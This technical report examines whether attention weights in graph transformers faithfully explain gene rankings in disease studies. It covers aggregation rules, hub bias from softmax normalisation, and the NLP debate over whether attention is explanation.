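# Attention weights in graph transformers as explanations, and the use of biological enrichment to check them

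## Graph transformers, gene networks and two meanings of "explanation"

A graph is a set of nodes and a set of edges, each joining two nodes. Biologists use graphs to record what they know or suspect about how genes work together. In a gene network, each node is a gene or the protein it encodes. An edge can mean that two genes' proteins bind, that one gene regulates the other, or that their activity rises and falls together across samples. In a protein interaction network, the edges represent recorded or predicted contacts between proteins. A gene's degree is its number of edges. Many genes have only a few edges, while a small number, called hubs, have hundreds.

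Graph neural networks are machine-learning models that take such a graph as input. Each node starts with a feature vector, a list of numbers such as the gene's measured activity (its expression) in a set of tissue samples. The model then updates all the vectors in layers. Joshi (2025), in *Transformers are Graph Neural Networks*, breaks each layer into three steps, together called message passing. For each node, the model first computes a message from every neighbour. It then combines these messages in a way that does not depend on their order, for instance by adding them up. Finally, it computes the node's new vector from the old vector and the combined message. After one layer a gene's vector reflects its direct neighbours, and after two layers it reflects their neighbours too. A small final network turns the vectors into the output the task requires, such as a label for each gene, a probability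 that two genes share an edge, or a diagnosis for a whole sample.

### The attention formula

If the model simply averages the messages, all neighbours count alike. Attention replaces the equal weights with weights that the model computes from the vectors themselves. In each layer the model multiplies the vector $h_i$ of node $i$ by three learned matrices, which gives a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. The query of node $i$ and the key of node $j$ determine how much weight $j$ gets when the model updates $i$. The value of $j$ is the content that the weight multiplies:

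$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp\left(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d} + b_{ij}\right)}{\sum_{m \in S(i)} \exp\left(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d} + b_{im}\right)}, \qquad z_i = \sum_{j \in S(i)} \alpha_{ij}\, v_j$$

Here $S(i)$ is the set of nodes that the design allows node $i$ to draw on, $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors, and $b_{ij}$ is a bias term that many models leave out. The first formula is a softmax, which turns any set of scores into positive shares that add up to 1. The share $\alpha_{ij}$ is the attention weight that node $i$ gives node $j$.

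Suppose gene A can attend to three genes, whose scores are 2, 1 and 0. The softmax gives them weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the first score rises to 3, the weights become about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The second gene loses more than half of its weight even though its score is unchanged. An attention weight therefore depends on the other candidates' scores as well as the gene's own.

The weighted sum $z_i$ is not yet the node's new vector. The model adds it to the old vector (a skip connection) and passes the result through a small network that treats each node separately (the feed-forward step). Leaving out some rescaling, the update is

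$$h_i^{\text{new}} = \text{FFN}(h_i + z_i)$$

A gene's own features can thus reach the next layer without passing through attention. Joshi points out that the feed-forward step has significantly more learnable parameters than the attention mechanism.

Each layer usually runs several attention computations, called heads, in parallel, each with its own query, key and value matrices. Each head produces its own table of weights. In the experiments in *A Generalization of Transformer Networks to Graphs*, Dwivedi and Bresson (2020) used models with ten layers of eight heads, which produce 80 attention matrices for one input. Anyone who wants a single number per gene has to decide how to combine these matrices.

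### Sparse, dense and biased attention

The main designs differ in the set $S(i)$ and the bias $b_{ij}$. In sparse attention, $S(i)$ contains only the neighbours of $i$ in the input graph, usually along with $i$ itself. Veličković, Cucurull and colleagues (2017) introduced a model of this kind in *Graph Attention Networks*. They computed the raw scores with a small neural network instead of the product of query and key, but applied the same softmax over neighbours. One of their four test datasets consisted of 24 protein interaction graphs from different human tissues, with 121 possible functional labels for each protein. They also wrote that analysing the learned weights "may lead to benefits in interpretability", as it had in machine translation.

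Dwivedi and Bresson kept the restriction to neighbours in their Graph Transformer because the edges of a real graph contain information worth building into the model, and because attention between all pairs becomes impossible when a graph has millions of nodes. Gene networks are smaller, but a network of 11,000 genes already has 121 million ordered pairs, and full attention would need a weight for each pair in every head of every layer.

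Dense attention lets every node draw on every other node. According to the review *Graph designs for deep learning–based multi-omics integration*, this is useful in biology because a regulatory gene may act on targets far away in the network, and a model with dense attention can learn such a dependency without an explicit edge for it. But the attention formula does not include the graph's edges, so designers have to supply the structure another way, often by adding numbers to each node's input that describe its position in the graph.

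Biased attention also covers all nodes but uses the term $b_{ij}$ to favour some pairs. The best-known example is Graphormer, introduced in *Do Transformers Really Perform Bad for Graph Representation?* (Ying, Cai and colleagues, 2021). It learns one bias for each shortest-path distance, so it can learn, for instance, to give distant nodes less weight. Graphormer also adds a learned vector for each node's degree to the node's input, so queries and keys can carry information about how well connected the node is. *GRAFT*, which predicts the genes that drive cancer, adds a bias to the attention between genes to steer it towards biologically meaningful relationships.

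Papers use the name "graph transformer" for different designs. The survey *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026) uses it for models in which every node attends to every other, while *Heterogeneous Graph Alignment for Joint Reasoning and Interpretability* (2026) uses it for a model in which each node draws only on itself and its direct neighbours. Shehzad, Xia and colleagues (2024) cover both local and global attention in their survey *Graph Transformers*. The shared name is partly justified because the mechanism is the same. Joshi shows that a transformer is a graph attention network on a graph where every pair of nodes has an edge. *Capacity-Controlled Global Attention for Graph Transformers* (2026) describes a hybrid layer, with a local message-passing branch beside a global attention branch, as the de facto backbone of the field. The global attention matrix in such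 a model covers only part of the information passed between nodes.

How closely attention weights match the input graph depends heavily on the model's design. El, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Mechanistic Interpretability of Graph Transformers via Attention Graphs*, trained the variants on seven datasets of academic papers, Wikipedia articles and university web pages. They combined each model's attention matrices into one, kept the large weights as edges, and compared the result with the input graph using the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 100 and penalises both missed and spurious edges. The models with a distance bias scored between 28 and 86. The dense models without a bias scored below 4 and spread their attention roughly evenly over neighbours and non-neighbours. The models had at most two layers and two heads, and none of the data was biological, so the figures may not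 carry over to gene networks. They are still a reason not to assume that a dense model's attention matches its input network.

### From attention weights to an "interpretable" model

Many biology studies also use attention weights to score genes, and they tend to follow the same steps. They train a model, turn its attention weights into a score for each gene, test whether the top-scoring genes are over-represented in known pathways (enrichment analysis), and conclude that the model is interpretable.

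Teji, Bandyopadhyay and Roy (2026), in *Graph Attention Based Prioritization of Disease Responsible Genes from Multimodal Alzheimer's Network*, go through the whole sequence with a method named NETRA. They start from a network of 11,229 genes, made by merging thirteen networks inferred from gene expression data, one of protein interactions and one of similarity in functional annotation. On this network they train a graph transformer with sparse attention to predict which pairs of genes share an edge. They track its success with the AUROC, which is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen pair with an edge higher than a randomly chosen pair without one. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The AUROC measures how well a model predicts, and two models can reach the same AUROC from quite different inputs.

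Teji and colleagues then add up the attention that each gene receives from all others, over all heads and layers, and rank the genes by the total. They test the ranking for enrichment using KEGG, a database that assigns genes to pathways and diseases. The genes that KEGG lists under Alzheimer's disease cluster near the top, with a normalized enrichment score of about 3.9, compared with 2.36 for the best of four conventional measures of a gene's position in the network. The paper describes its results as "interpretable relevance scores aligned with known AD biology".

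The model that produced these weights was trained to predict edges, not to tell patients from healthy people. If the weights do explain an output, that output is the reconstruction of a gene network, and the enrichment result is the only evidence connecting it to Alzheimer's disease.

*Transcriptome Transformer* trains two versions of a patient survival model, one of which also learns to predict clinical features. It compares the total attention on each gene between the versions, selects the genes whose attention rose significantly, and runs pathway enrichment on them. The survey *Transformers for single-cell RNA sequencing* describes T-GEM, a cancer model whose attention can be used to extract a gene network. The network's hubs are likely cancer marker genes, which the survey cites as evidence of the model's "interpretative capability".

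### Faithfulness and plausibility

In these conclusions, "interpretable" can mean either that the model's output depended on these genes or that the genes fit what biologists already believe. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, drew this distinction for models that process language. They use "faithfulness" for how accurately an explanation reflects the model's reasoning process, and "plausibility" for how convincing it is to people. They consider it dangerous to confuse the two, and give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation that has little to do with how the model arrived at it.

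Either property can occur without the other. Suppose a graph transformer receives the gene expression of one brain sample and outputs the probability that the donor had Alzheimer's disease. In the training data, most of the patients were women and most of the healthy donors were men. The model learns to use a few genes on the Y chromosome, and the explanation ranks those genes at the top. Setting them to their average values lowers the AUROC from 0.92 to 0.55, so the explanation is faithful. It is also implausible, because the enrichment analysis finds no Alzheimer's pathway. The explanation is still very useful, because it shows that the model relies on the donor's sex and should not be trusted.

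A second hypothetical model for the same task gives its highest attention ranks to well-known Alzheimer's genes, and the enrichment is strong. When the researchers set the top fifty genes to their average values, the AUROC stays at 0.92, just as it does for fifty genes picked at random, because the predictions come from genes much further down the list. The explanation is plausible but unfaithful. Researchers relying on enrichment analysis would have accepted it and rejected the first model's explanation.

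The intervention in both stories is an ablation, which means disabling part of the input or the model and measuring how much the output changes. Jacovi and Goldberg describe two forms, removing the features that an explanation ranks highest and keeping only those features. *Language as the Interface* (2026) applies both to real data, using models that predict the electrical behaviour of neurons from their gene expression. Its ranking comes from a gradient-based method, not from attention, but the test would work for any ranking. The researchers reset either the top genes or all the others to a baseline profile, recomputed the predictions, and compared the change in accuracy with the change for twenty random gene sets of the same size. They removed genes in sets because a single gene makes up about one part in 1,300 of the model's summary of a cell, so removing it alone has a negligible effect.

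Ablation does not completely settle whether an explanation is faithful. Nobody can observe a model's reasoning directly, so researchers have to use proxies that rest on different assumptions, and their conclusions can vary across tasks and models (*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, 2026). Gene expression levels are also strongly correlated, so resetting some genes while leaving their partners unchanged can create a sample unlike anything in the training data. Jacovi and Goldberg would ask how faithful an explanation is, for which models and which inputs, rather than whether it is faithful.

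They are stricter about what may count as evidence. They argue that a test of faithfulness should not use answers supplied by people, because those answers express what the model ought to have done. A pathway database is a collection of such answers. *Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* (2022) similarly points out that, in graphs, several different rationales can lead to the correct label, and a trained model may have picked up only one of them, or another one entirely. Agreement with the expected rationale is therefore weak evidence about the model.

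A biologist might reasonably reply that a good list of candidate genes is worth having however the model works. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) treats learning about the biology as a separate goal from explaining the model, with its own methods. It compares two versions of Shapley values, a technique that divides a prediction among the inputs. For a model of loan decisions, where applicants want to know what would change the outcome, the version that intervenes on inputs one by one worked better. For a sparse model of gene expression, the version that lets correlated genes share the credit recovered more of the truly relevant ones. A method that is better at finding relevant genes may therefore describe the model less accurately.

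But someone who takes this position needs evidence about the biology, and agreement with known pathways is weak evidence for anything new. *Toward trustworthy virtual cells* (Li, Aziz and colleagues, 2026) warns against accepting biologically plausible explanations simply because they align with known pathways. Some developers of attention-based models are similarly cautious. *OmicsTransformer* notes that attention weights are not guaranteed to be faithful explanations, and uses a different method to score its features. *ADInteractome*, which looks for gene interactions in Alzheimer's disease, uses attention only to rank possible interactions as hypotheses. It then checks the ranked interactions against outside biological evidence, enrichment, network structure and simulated perturbations, and does not treat a single raw attention weight as direct evidence of a molecular interaction.

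## How attention matrices are turned into a gene ranking

A graph transformer computes one attention matrix per head in each layer for every input. In *Rigorous validation of graph-based network analysis reappraises biologically coherent ADHD-associated transcriptomic modules*, Ali (2026) trained a graph attention network to distinguish people with attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) from controls using the activity of 300 genes in their blood. The network has two heads in its first layer and one in its second, so a single pass over the 76 participants yields 228 matrices, each with 300 rows and 300 columns. Ranking the genes requires reducing these matrices to 300 numbers, one per gene. Studies use several rules to do this, and the choice of rule can change which genes rank first, even for the same trained model.

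In a model with $n$ genes, $L$ layers and $H$ heads per layer, $\alpha_{ij}^{(k,\ell)}$ is the attention weight from gene $i$ to gene $j$ in head $k$ of layer $\ell$. The weights from gene $i$ form row $i$ of the attention matrix and always sum to 1, but the weights to gene $j$, which form column $j$, can have a large or small sum.

### Averaging over heads and layers

The simplest way to reduce the number of matrices is to take their mean:

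$$\bar\alpha_{ij} = \frac{1}{LH}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\sum_{k=1}^{H}\alpha_{ij}^{(k,\ell)}$$

Each row of the mean matrix still adds up to 1, so its entries are still shares, but averaging removes the differences between heads. A gene that gets 0.9 in one head and 0.1 in another ends up with 0.5, the same as a gene that gets 0.5 in both.

Erel, Dünkel and colleagues (2025), in *Attention (as Discrete-Time Markov) Chains*, treat an attention matrix as the probabilities that a walker moves from one node to another. Averaging over heads then mixes several walks in equal parts. They consider this reasonable if the walks are similar, but they also cite findings that some heads in large transformers are uninformative, in which case averaging may dilute the signal from the others. El and colleagues found that any two heads in the same layer of their small models correlated positively, though most weakly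 in the dense models. Correlations between layers were weaker than those between heads, so they averaged over heads but not over layers.

Layers are also harder to average because the same gene's vector carries different information in each. By the second layer, gene B's vector already includes information from its neighbours, so a weight on B is partly a weight on them. Some studies avoid this problem by using a single layer. *Decoding positive selection in Mycobacterium tuberculosis with phylogeny-guided graph attention models* uses the first layer by default, averages its heads, and maps both directions of an edge to one undirected edge. Combining the directions also loses information, because a gene with a single neighbour must give that neighbour a weight of 1, while the neighbour may give the gene a weight of 0.01.

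An averaged attention matrix can be used to rank pairs of genes. *Highly accurate disease diagnosis and highly reproducible biomarker identification with PathFormer* uses the mean over all layers and patients as the connection strength of each gene pair. Ranking single genes requires another step that reduces the matrix to one score per gene.

### Summing incoming attention

The usual choice is to add up each column:

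$$s_j = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\sum_{k=1}^{H}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\alpha_{ij}^{(k,\ell)}$$

Teji and colleagues use this score in NETRA. Summing over heads and layers gives the same ranking as averaging, because the two results differ only by the constant factor $LH$. The score measures how much attention a gene receives in total but not where it comes from, so weights of 0.02 from each of fifty genes add as much as a weight of 1 from a single gene. The weights from each gene sum to 1 in each head of each layer, so the average score across genes is always 1 per head and layer, and one gene's score can rise only if others fall.

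Dividing a gene's summed attention weights by its number of edges can change the ranking. Suppose one gene receives a weight of 0.05 from each of 100 neighbours and another receives 0.5 from each of two. The first gene ranks higher by sum (5 versus 1) but lower by mean (0.05 versus 0.5). Ali scored each gene by the mean weight over all its edges and all participants.

The sum has to run down the columns, so that it adds up the attention each gene receives. Each row contains the attention a gene gives, which the softmax normalises to 1, so summing along the rows gives 1 for every gene in every head and layer. In *Amogel*, Tan, Ong and colleagues (2025) classify cancer subtypes with a two-layer graph attention network and rank genes by attention. Their printed formula for the score of gene $i$ sums $\alpha_{ij}$ over $j$, the same index over which their softmax normalises, so taken literally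 it gives all genes the same score. They do report a top 100, so their code presumably sums over the other index.

In *Deep Learning-Based Identification of Pathogenicity Genes in Phytophthora infestans Using Time-Series Transcriptomics*, Dai, Lu and colleagues (2026) use a similar formula in a transformer without an input graph to find potato genes involved in late blight. They define $\alpha_{ij}$ as the attention that $i$ allocates to $j$, average it over $j$, and describe the result as attention received. In a standard attention layer, this average is $1/n$ for every gene. Their published scores vary, so either the printed indices are reversed or the variation comes from a separate convolutional attention score that they mix in.

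The direction of the arrows adds to the confusion. *Integration of multi-source gene interaction networks and omics data* notes that in a directed graph, node $i$ attends to the nodes that point to it. Information flows from $j$ to $i$, while in the terms used here $i$ gives attention to $j$. Adding up the weights on all arrows arriving at a gene therefore means adding up a row. The program would still run and produce a ranked list, but the scores would differ only by rounding error.

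### Reading the weights of one target node

When a prediction depends on one particular node $t$, a study can read that node's row and ignore the rest. Taking the last layer and averaging its heads gives

$$s_j(t) = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{k=1}^{H}\alpha_{tj}^{(k,L)}$$

*drGT* (Inoue, Lee and colleagues, 2024) uses this rule to rank genes by the attention they receive from a given drug's node. Hubs gain nothing from having many neighbours, since only one node's weights count. However, the score leaves out all earlier layers, and therefore any information that reached the target through intermediate nodes. Scores are also hard to compare between targets, because a node with five neighbours gives each an average weight of 0.2, while a node with 500 gives each an average of 0.002.

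Many disease models have no such target. The networks of Ali and of Tan and colleagues average the final vectors of all genes and pass the result to a classifier, so every gene's row counts equally. The average of all rows is the column sum divided by $n$, so summing the incoming attention in the last layer follows the computation in Ali's network fairly closely. Adding the first layer's column sums would make the score a poorer match, because information from the first layer reaches the output only through the second. Tan and colleagues use concatenation and skip connections with each attention layer, so some first-layer information can bypass the second layer's attention, and the last layer's sums alone would miss it.

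### Multiplying matrices across layers

If gene A gives B a weight of 0.6 in layer 2, and B gave C a weight of 0.5 in layer 1, some information from C has reached A through B. Multiplying the two weights gives 0.3 for this path. The matrix product $A^{(2)}A^{(1)}$ does this for every intermediate gene and adds up the results. El and colleagues combine the layers of their Attention Graphs this way. *Faithful and Accurate Self-Attention Attribution for Message Passing Neural Networks* (Shin, Li and colleagues, 2024) also multiplies weights along paths, in a method called GATT that scores edges for one target node.

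The plain product leaves out the skip connection, through which a gene's old vector is added to the new one. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, include it in a method called attention rollout. They first average the heads in each layer and then mix the result with the identity matrix $I$, in which every node gives all its weight to itself:

$$\tilde A^{(\ell)} = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}A^{(\ell)} + \tfrac{1}{2}I\right)\tilde A^{(\ell-1)}, \qquad \tilde A^{(0)} = I$$

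In the example, the weight of each step is now halved, so the path from C through B contributes 0.075. The remaining weight goes to paths on which A or B keeps its own vector for a layer. The rows of the resulting matrix still add up to 1. Rollout replaces the averaging over layers, but researchers still have to choose between reading one row for a single target and summing the columns for all targets.

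Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a language model with six layers and eight heads, which predicted whether the next verb in a sentence should be singular or plural. For 2,000 sentences, they blanked out the words one at a time, measured how much the probability of the correct answer changed, and compared these changes with the attention scores. In the last layer, the average rank correlation was 0.29 for raw attention and 0.71 for rollout. The correlation for raw attention in the first layer was nearly as high, at 0.69. They also tested a model that classifies the sentiment of sentences, this time comparing the scores with a gradient-based measure of importance. All correlations in this test were low, including 0.09 for raw attention in the last layer and 0.13 for rollout.

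Abnar and Zuidema caution that rollout makes many simplifying assumptions. One is that attention and the skip connection contribute equally. Their real proportions depend on the lengths of the two vectors being added, which vary from gene to gene. Rollout also ignores the feed-forward steps. Cui, Fan and Chen (2026), in *Transformer Interpretability from Perspective of Attention and Gradient*, point out that it leaves out the final classifier as well. It therefore gives the same ranking whichever diagnosis one wants to explain. Before averaging the heads, some later methods multiply each attention weight by its gradient, which measures how strongly the output for a chosen class responds to a small change in that weight.

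Neither rollout nor the simpler rules use the value vectors. Kim and Park (2026), in *Global Importance Estimation for KV Cache Eviction*, multiply each word's attention-based score by the length of its value vector when ranking which words a language model should keep in memory. The same reasoning applies to genes. If one gene has a weight of 0.5 and a value vector of length 0.1, its contribution has length 0.05. A second gene with a weight of 0.1 and a value vector of length 2 contributes 0.2, which is four times as much with a fifth of the attention.

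### How normalisation favours hubs

In a sparse graph transformer, the attention a node receives depends on the graph's structure even if the model has learned nothing. The derivation and examples below are original to this report and require only the softmax formula.

Suppose gene $i$ has $d_i$ neighbours, and no gene attends to itself. If the model has no preferences, the softmax gives each neighbour $1/d_i$. In one head of one layer, gene $j$ then receives

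$$b_j = \sum_{i \in N(j)} \frac{1}{d_i}$$

where $N(j)$ is the set of its neighbours. A neighbour with no other connections contributes 1, and a neighbour with 100 connections contributes 0.01. A gene therefore scores high if it has many neighbours, and especially if those neighbours have few others to attend to. If all neighbours have the same degree $d$, the score is simply $d_j/d$.

The same quantity describes a random walk. Pick a gene at random and move to one of its neighbours at random. The probability of ending up at gene $j$ is $b_j/n$. Erel and colleagues make the general point that summing the columns of an attention matrix amounts to one step of a walk from a uniform start. PageRank, Google's algorithm for ranking web pages, follows such a walk for many steps, with an occasional jump to a random node:

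$$\pi_j = \frac{1-c}{n} + c\sum_{i \in N(j)}\frac{\pi_i}{d_i}$$

Here $c$ is the probability of following an edge rather than jumping. If the calculation starts from $\pi_i = 1/n$ for every gene, the first round gives gene $j$ a score of $(1-c)/n + c\,b_j/n$, which ranks the genes in the same order as $b_j$. Later rounds can change the order, but the final ranking tends to stay close. Incoming attention with uniform weights therefore approximates a PageRank score.

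Both Erel and colleagues and Kim and Park run PageRank on the learned attention weights, so that attention from a node counts for more if that node itself receives a lot of attention. In Kim and Park's tests on a language model, this was better than direct attention at predicting which words the model would attend to later. The method is harder to justify for a gene network with two layers, because information there travels at most two steps, while PageRank's random walk continues for many.

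Learned weights add to or subtract from $b_j$, but the graph limits by how much, and in some graphs they cannot change the top rank. One example is a hub with four leaves (genes connected only to the hub). Each leaf has one neighbour, and a softmax over one candidate gives 1 whatever the score, so the hub receives $4 \times 1 = 4$. The hub's own weights sum to 1, so the leaves receive $1/4$ on average. Training can change how that weight is divided, but no leaf can receive more than 1. The hub therefore ranks first whether the model is untrained, fully trained, or trained on shuffled labels.

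The other rules give different results on the same five genes. The table is based on column sums of the combined matrix for two layers with one head each.

| Rule | Hub | Average leaf | Can a leaf overtake the hub? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of the two layers | 4 | 0.25 | No |
| Product of the two layers | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Rollout, with identity term | 2.5 | 0.625 | No |

In the plain product, all the attention that the leaves give the hub in layer 2 passes on to the leaves in layer 1. A leaf to which the hub gives 0.7 in layer 1 scores 2.8, well above the hub's score. With the identity term added, the hub ranks first again, whatever the learned weights are.

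A graph with seven genes leaves more room. Gene H has five neighbours and gene K has three. All three of K's neighbours are also connected to H, while H's other two neighbours are leaves. With uniform attention H scores $1 + 1 + 3 \times \tfrac{1}{2} = 3.5$ and K scores 1.5. Now let each shared neighbour give K a share $x$ and H the rest:

$$s_H = 2 + 3(1-x) = 5 - 3x, \qquad s_K = 3x$$

K ranks above H only if $x$ is greater than $5/6$. This means the shared neighbours must give K more than five times the weight they give H, and a model could learn the required difference of about 1.6 between the scores that enter the softmax. But if H had a third leaf, its score would be $6 - 3x$, and K could never rank above it because $x$ is always below 1.

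In a graph without self-loops, a gene's score in each head and layer lies between the number of leaves attached to it and its total number of neighbours. A gene with three neighbours can therefore never score above 3, however relevant it is to the disease. The attention weights have much more influence on the order of genes with similar connections. In the seven-gene graph, one of H's leaves can rank above a shared neighbour, depending on how H and K distribute their weights.

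Pooling many heads moves the ranking further towards $b_j$. If one head raises a gene's weight and another lowers it, the two deviations cancel, but every head adds $b_j$ to the sum. In a model with 80 attention matrices, the learned part has much effect on the total only if it is consistent across many of them.

Self-loops and dense attention both weaken the bias. Self-loops, which Shin and colleagues describe as a standard part of graph attention layers, allow a leaf to attend to itself. Uniform weights then give the hub in the five-gene example a score of 2.2 and each leaf 0.7, and a trained model can reverse this order. In dense attention, each gene's weights are normalised over the same $n$ genes, so uniform weights give every gene a score of exactly 1. Normalisation therefore no longer favours high-degree genes, although degree can still influence the weights if it is part of the input,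 as in Graphormer.

### Averaging over samples and cells

Models that process one patient or cell at a time score every gene separately for each patient or cell, and studies usually report the mean. Among 100 patients, for example, 20 might have a distinct disease subtype. If gene X has an incoming attention of 3.0 in those 20 patients and 0.5 in the other 80, its mean is 1.0. Gene Y, with 1.2 in everyone, ranks higher, although X is the gene that distinguishes the subtype. The problem can be worse for single cells. A cell type that makes up 2 per cent of the sample supplies only 2 per cent of the scores being averaged, even if the disease acts mainly in those cells.

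Dai and colleagues deliberately reduce the scores of variable genes by multiplying each gene's mean score by $\exp(-\gamma\,\mathrm{CV})$, where CV is the standard deviation across samples divided by the mean and $\gamma$ sets the size of the penalty. This is a sensible precaution against noise in a dataset of 18 samples, but the formula penalizes real differences between patients as much as noise. In the example, X has a CV of 1, so with $\gamma = 1$ its score drops from 1.0 to 0.37, while Y's score stays at 1.2.

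Comparing groups avoids part of the problem. Besides the overall mean, Ali computed each edge's mean attention in people with ADHD minus its mean in controls. All participants in a training run share the same graph, so the weight an edge would get under uniform attention is the same in both groups and drops out of the difference. Opposite changes in different patient subtypes can still cancel out, for instance if an edge gains attention in half of the patients and loses as much in the other half. Ali considers this a possible reason for the lack of a clear signal in the gene expression data, where the signatures of different forms of ADHD may "partially cancel out when averaged together".

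NETRA has no attention scores for individual patients, because its graph transformer runs on a single network. The networks are inferred before training from the pooled expression data of all donors, so no later scoring rule can separate the donors.

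## Why an attention weight may or may not show what a model relied on

Ranking genes by attention explains a model only if nodes that receive more attention have more influence on its output. Researchers first tested this assumption on language models in an exchange of papers that began in 2019.

Most models in the early papers classify texts and are simpler than a graph transformer. A recurrent network called a BiLSTM processes the text forwards and backwards and produces a vector for each word that also reflects the words around it. A single attention layer then gives each vector a weight, and a final layer turns the weighted sum into a prediction. Each text has only one set of attention weights, so there is no need to combine weights from several heads or layers.

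### Two tests of attention

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) named two properties that attention weights should have if they explain predictions. The weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and different weights should lead to a different prediction. They used datasets of film reviews, tweets about drug side effects, news articles, and hospital discharge summaries, as well as datasets for answering questions and comparing two sentences.

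For the first property, they compared attention with two other measures. One was the gradient, which measures how strongly the output responds to a small change in a word's input. The other was leave-one-out, the change in the output when they deleted the word. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings have the same order and 0 if they are unrelated. On the film reviews, attention had a tau of 0.37 with the gradient and about 0.3 with leave-one-out. On newsgroup posts about hockey or baseball, attention's tau with the gradient was only 0.08 for one class and 0.13 for the other. Leave-one-out agreed better with the gradient than with attention, by more than 0.2 on average.

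Kendall's tau may understate the agreement, because it gives the order of hundreds of nearly irrelevant words as much weight as that of the top few. *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models* (2020) therefore used Pearson's correlation, in which large weights count for more, and found 0.72 between attention and gradients on the newsgroup posts. Jain and Wallace had already considered this objection and replied that the same noise should also have lowered the agreement between the gradient and leave-one-out. Both findings can be true if attention identifies the most important words fairly well but ranks the rest badly. A study that discusses its top ten genes would then be better supported than one that uses the order of thousands.

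For the second property, Jain and Wallace kept the trained model fixed and changed only its attention weights. They first shuffled the weights at random, then searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that changed the output by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). In one negative review, the original weights highlighted the word "waste" and the alternative weights highlighted "was", but the model's score stayed at 0.01. They found such alternatives for many texts in every dataset. The main exception was the records of patients whom the model classified as diabetic. A few words indicate this diagnosis almost unmistakably, and moving attention away from them did change the output. *An Analysis of Attention over Clinical Notes for Predictive Tasks* (2019) repeated both tests on medical records and again found only a modest correlation between attention weights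 and gradients for BiLSTM models.

### Removing the items with the most attention

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested attention by removing some of the weights. They trained classifiers on questions from Yahoo Answers and on three collections of reviews. Their main model applies attention first to the words in each sentence and then to the sentences. They set the weights of chosen sentences to zero, rescaled the others to add up to 1, and recomputed the prediction.

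Removing the sentence with the most attention usually changed the output more than removing a random one. But in 84 to 90 per cent of the documents, depending on the dataset, neither removal changed the predicted class, even though the documents typically had ten sentences or fewer. This is not necessarily evidence against attention, because a question about sport may contain several sentences that each reveal the topic, and then no ranking could identify a single decisive one.

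Serrano and Smith removed items one after another, starting at the top of a ranking, until the predicted class changed. A good ranking should need few removals. The attention ranking often needed fewer than a random order, but in many cases clearly more than a ranking by gradient. In all 16 tested models that, like a BiLSTM, mix information between words before the attention layer, documents where the gradient ranking needed fewer removals outnumbered those where the attention ranking did by at least 1.6 to 1. Serrano and Smith use the gradient ranking only as evidence that removing a smaller set of items could change the predicted class and that the attention ranking didn't identify that set, not as the correct ranking. They conclude that attention is a noisy predictor of importance and "by no means a fail-safe indicator".

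### The reply by Wiegreffe and Pinter

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but objected to the experiment with alternative weights. A trained model computes its attention weights using parameters learned jointly with the rest of the model. Jain and Wallace had replaced the weights directly, separately for each text, so they had not shown that any trained model would produce the alternatives. The film reviews in their data also average 179 words, so many different sets of weights can give the same score. Finding another set does not prove the original wrong, since attention, in Wiegreffe and Pinter's words, provides "an explanation; not the explanation".

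They proposed four tests of their own. In the first, they trained the model with equal weights on all words. The F1 score (on a scale from 0 to 1) fell from 0.775 to 0.706 on the diabetes dataset, but only from 0.964 to 0.960 on one of the two news datasets. They dropped both news datasets because a task that the model can do without attention is no use for testing whether attention explains predictions.

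The second test measured how much the weights vary by chance, by training the same model eight times from different random starting points. The weights stayed surprisingly similar between runs on short film-review sentences. They differed considerably for patients without diabetes, so it is less remarkable that Jain and Wallace could find very different weights for these patients.

The third test used fixed attention weights from different sources in a simpler classifier that processes each word without seeing its neighbours. The table lists the classifier's F1 scores.

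| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Review sentences | Full reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple classifier itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Taken from the trained BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Taken from the adversarial model | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The simple classifier did better with the BiLSTM's attention weights than with weights it learned itself, so the BiLSTM's weights contain information about which words matter for the task. This is good evidence that attention weights are not arbitrary. It is weaker evidence of faithfulness, because it shows that the weights are useful to a different model, not that the BiLSTM's own output depended on the highlighted words.

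The adversarial model in the last row comes from the fourth test. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a complete second model to make the same predictions as the first with attention weights as different as possible. On the full reviews, it matched the original's F1 score, while its weights differed from the original's by 0.41 out of a maximum of 0.69. Two models can therefore have different attention weights and make nearly the same predictions, although the weights could not change as much as in Jain and Wallace's experiment without affecting the predictions. The simple classifier also performed poorly with the adversarial weights on all datasets except anaemia.

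The two sides disagree about what the second model proves. If the predictions alone must determine the explanation, the second model rules attention out as an explanation. But two models can reach the same prediction in different ways, and each set of weights might correctly describe its own model. Wiegreffe and Pinter say that whether attention is an explanation depends on whether one wants a plausible explanation or a faithful one. They also say that their results should make anyone hoping for one true, faithful interpretation cautious.

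Later studies found that the answer also varies with the task and the type of attention. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports some of the most favourable results. It measured agreement using a version of Kendall's tau that gives more weight to highly attended words. The average was 0.92 for a BiLSTM with additive attention, which computes its scores with a small neural network, but only 0.45 for dot-product attention across all models and datasets. Most graph transformers use a dot product of query and key, so they resemble the less favourable case.

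### Why not use a saliency method?

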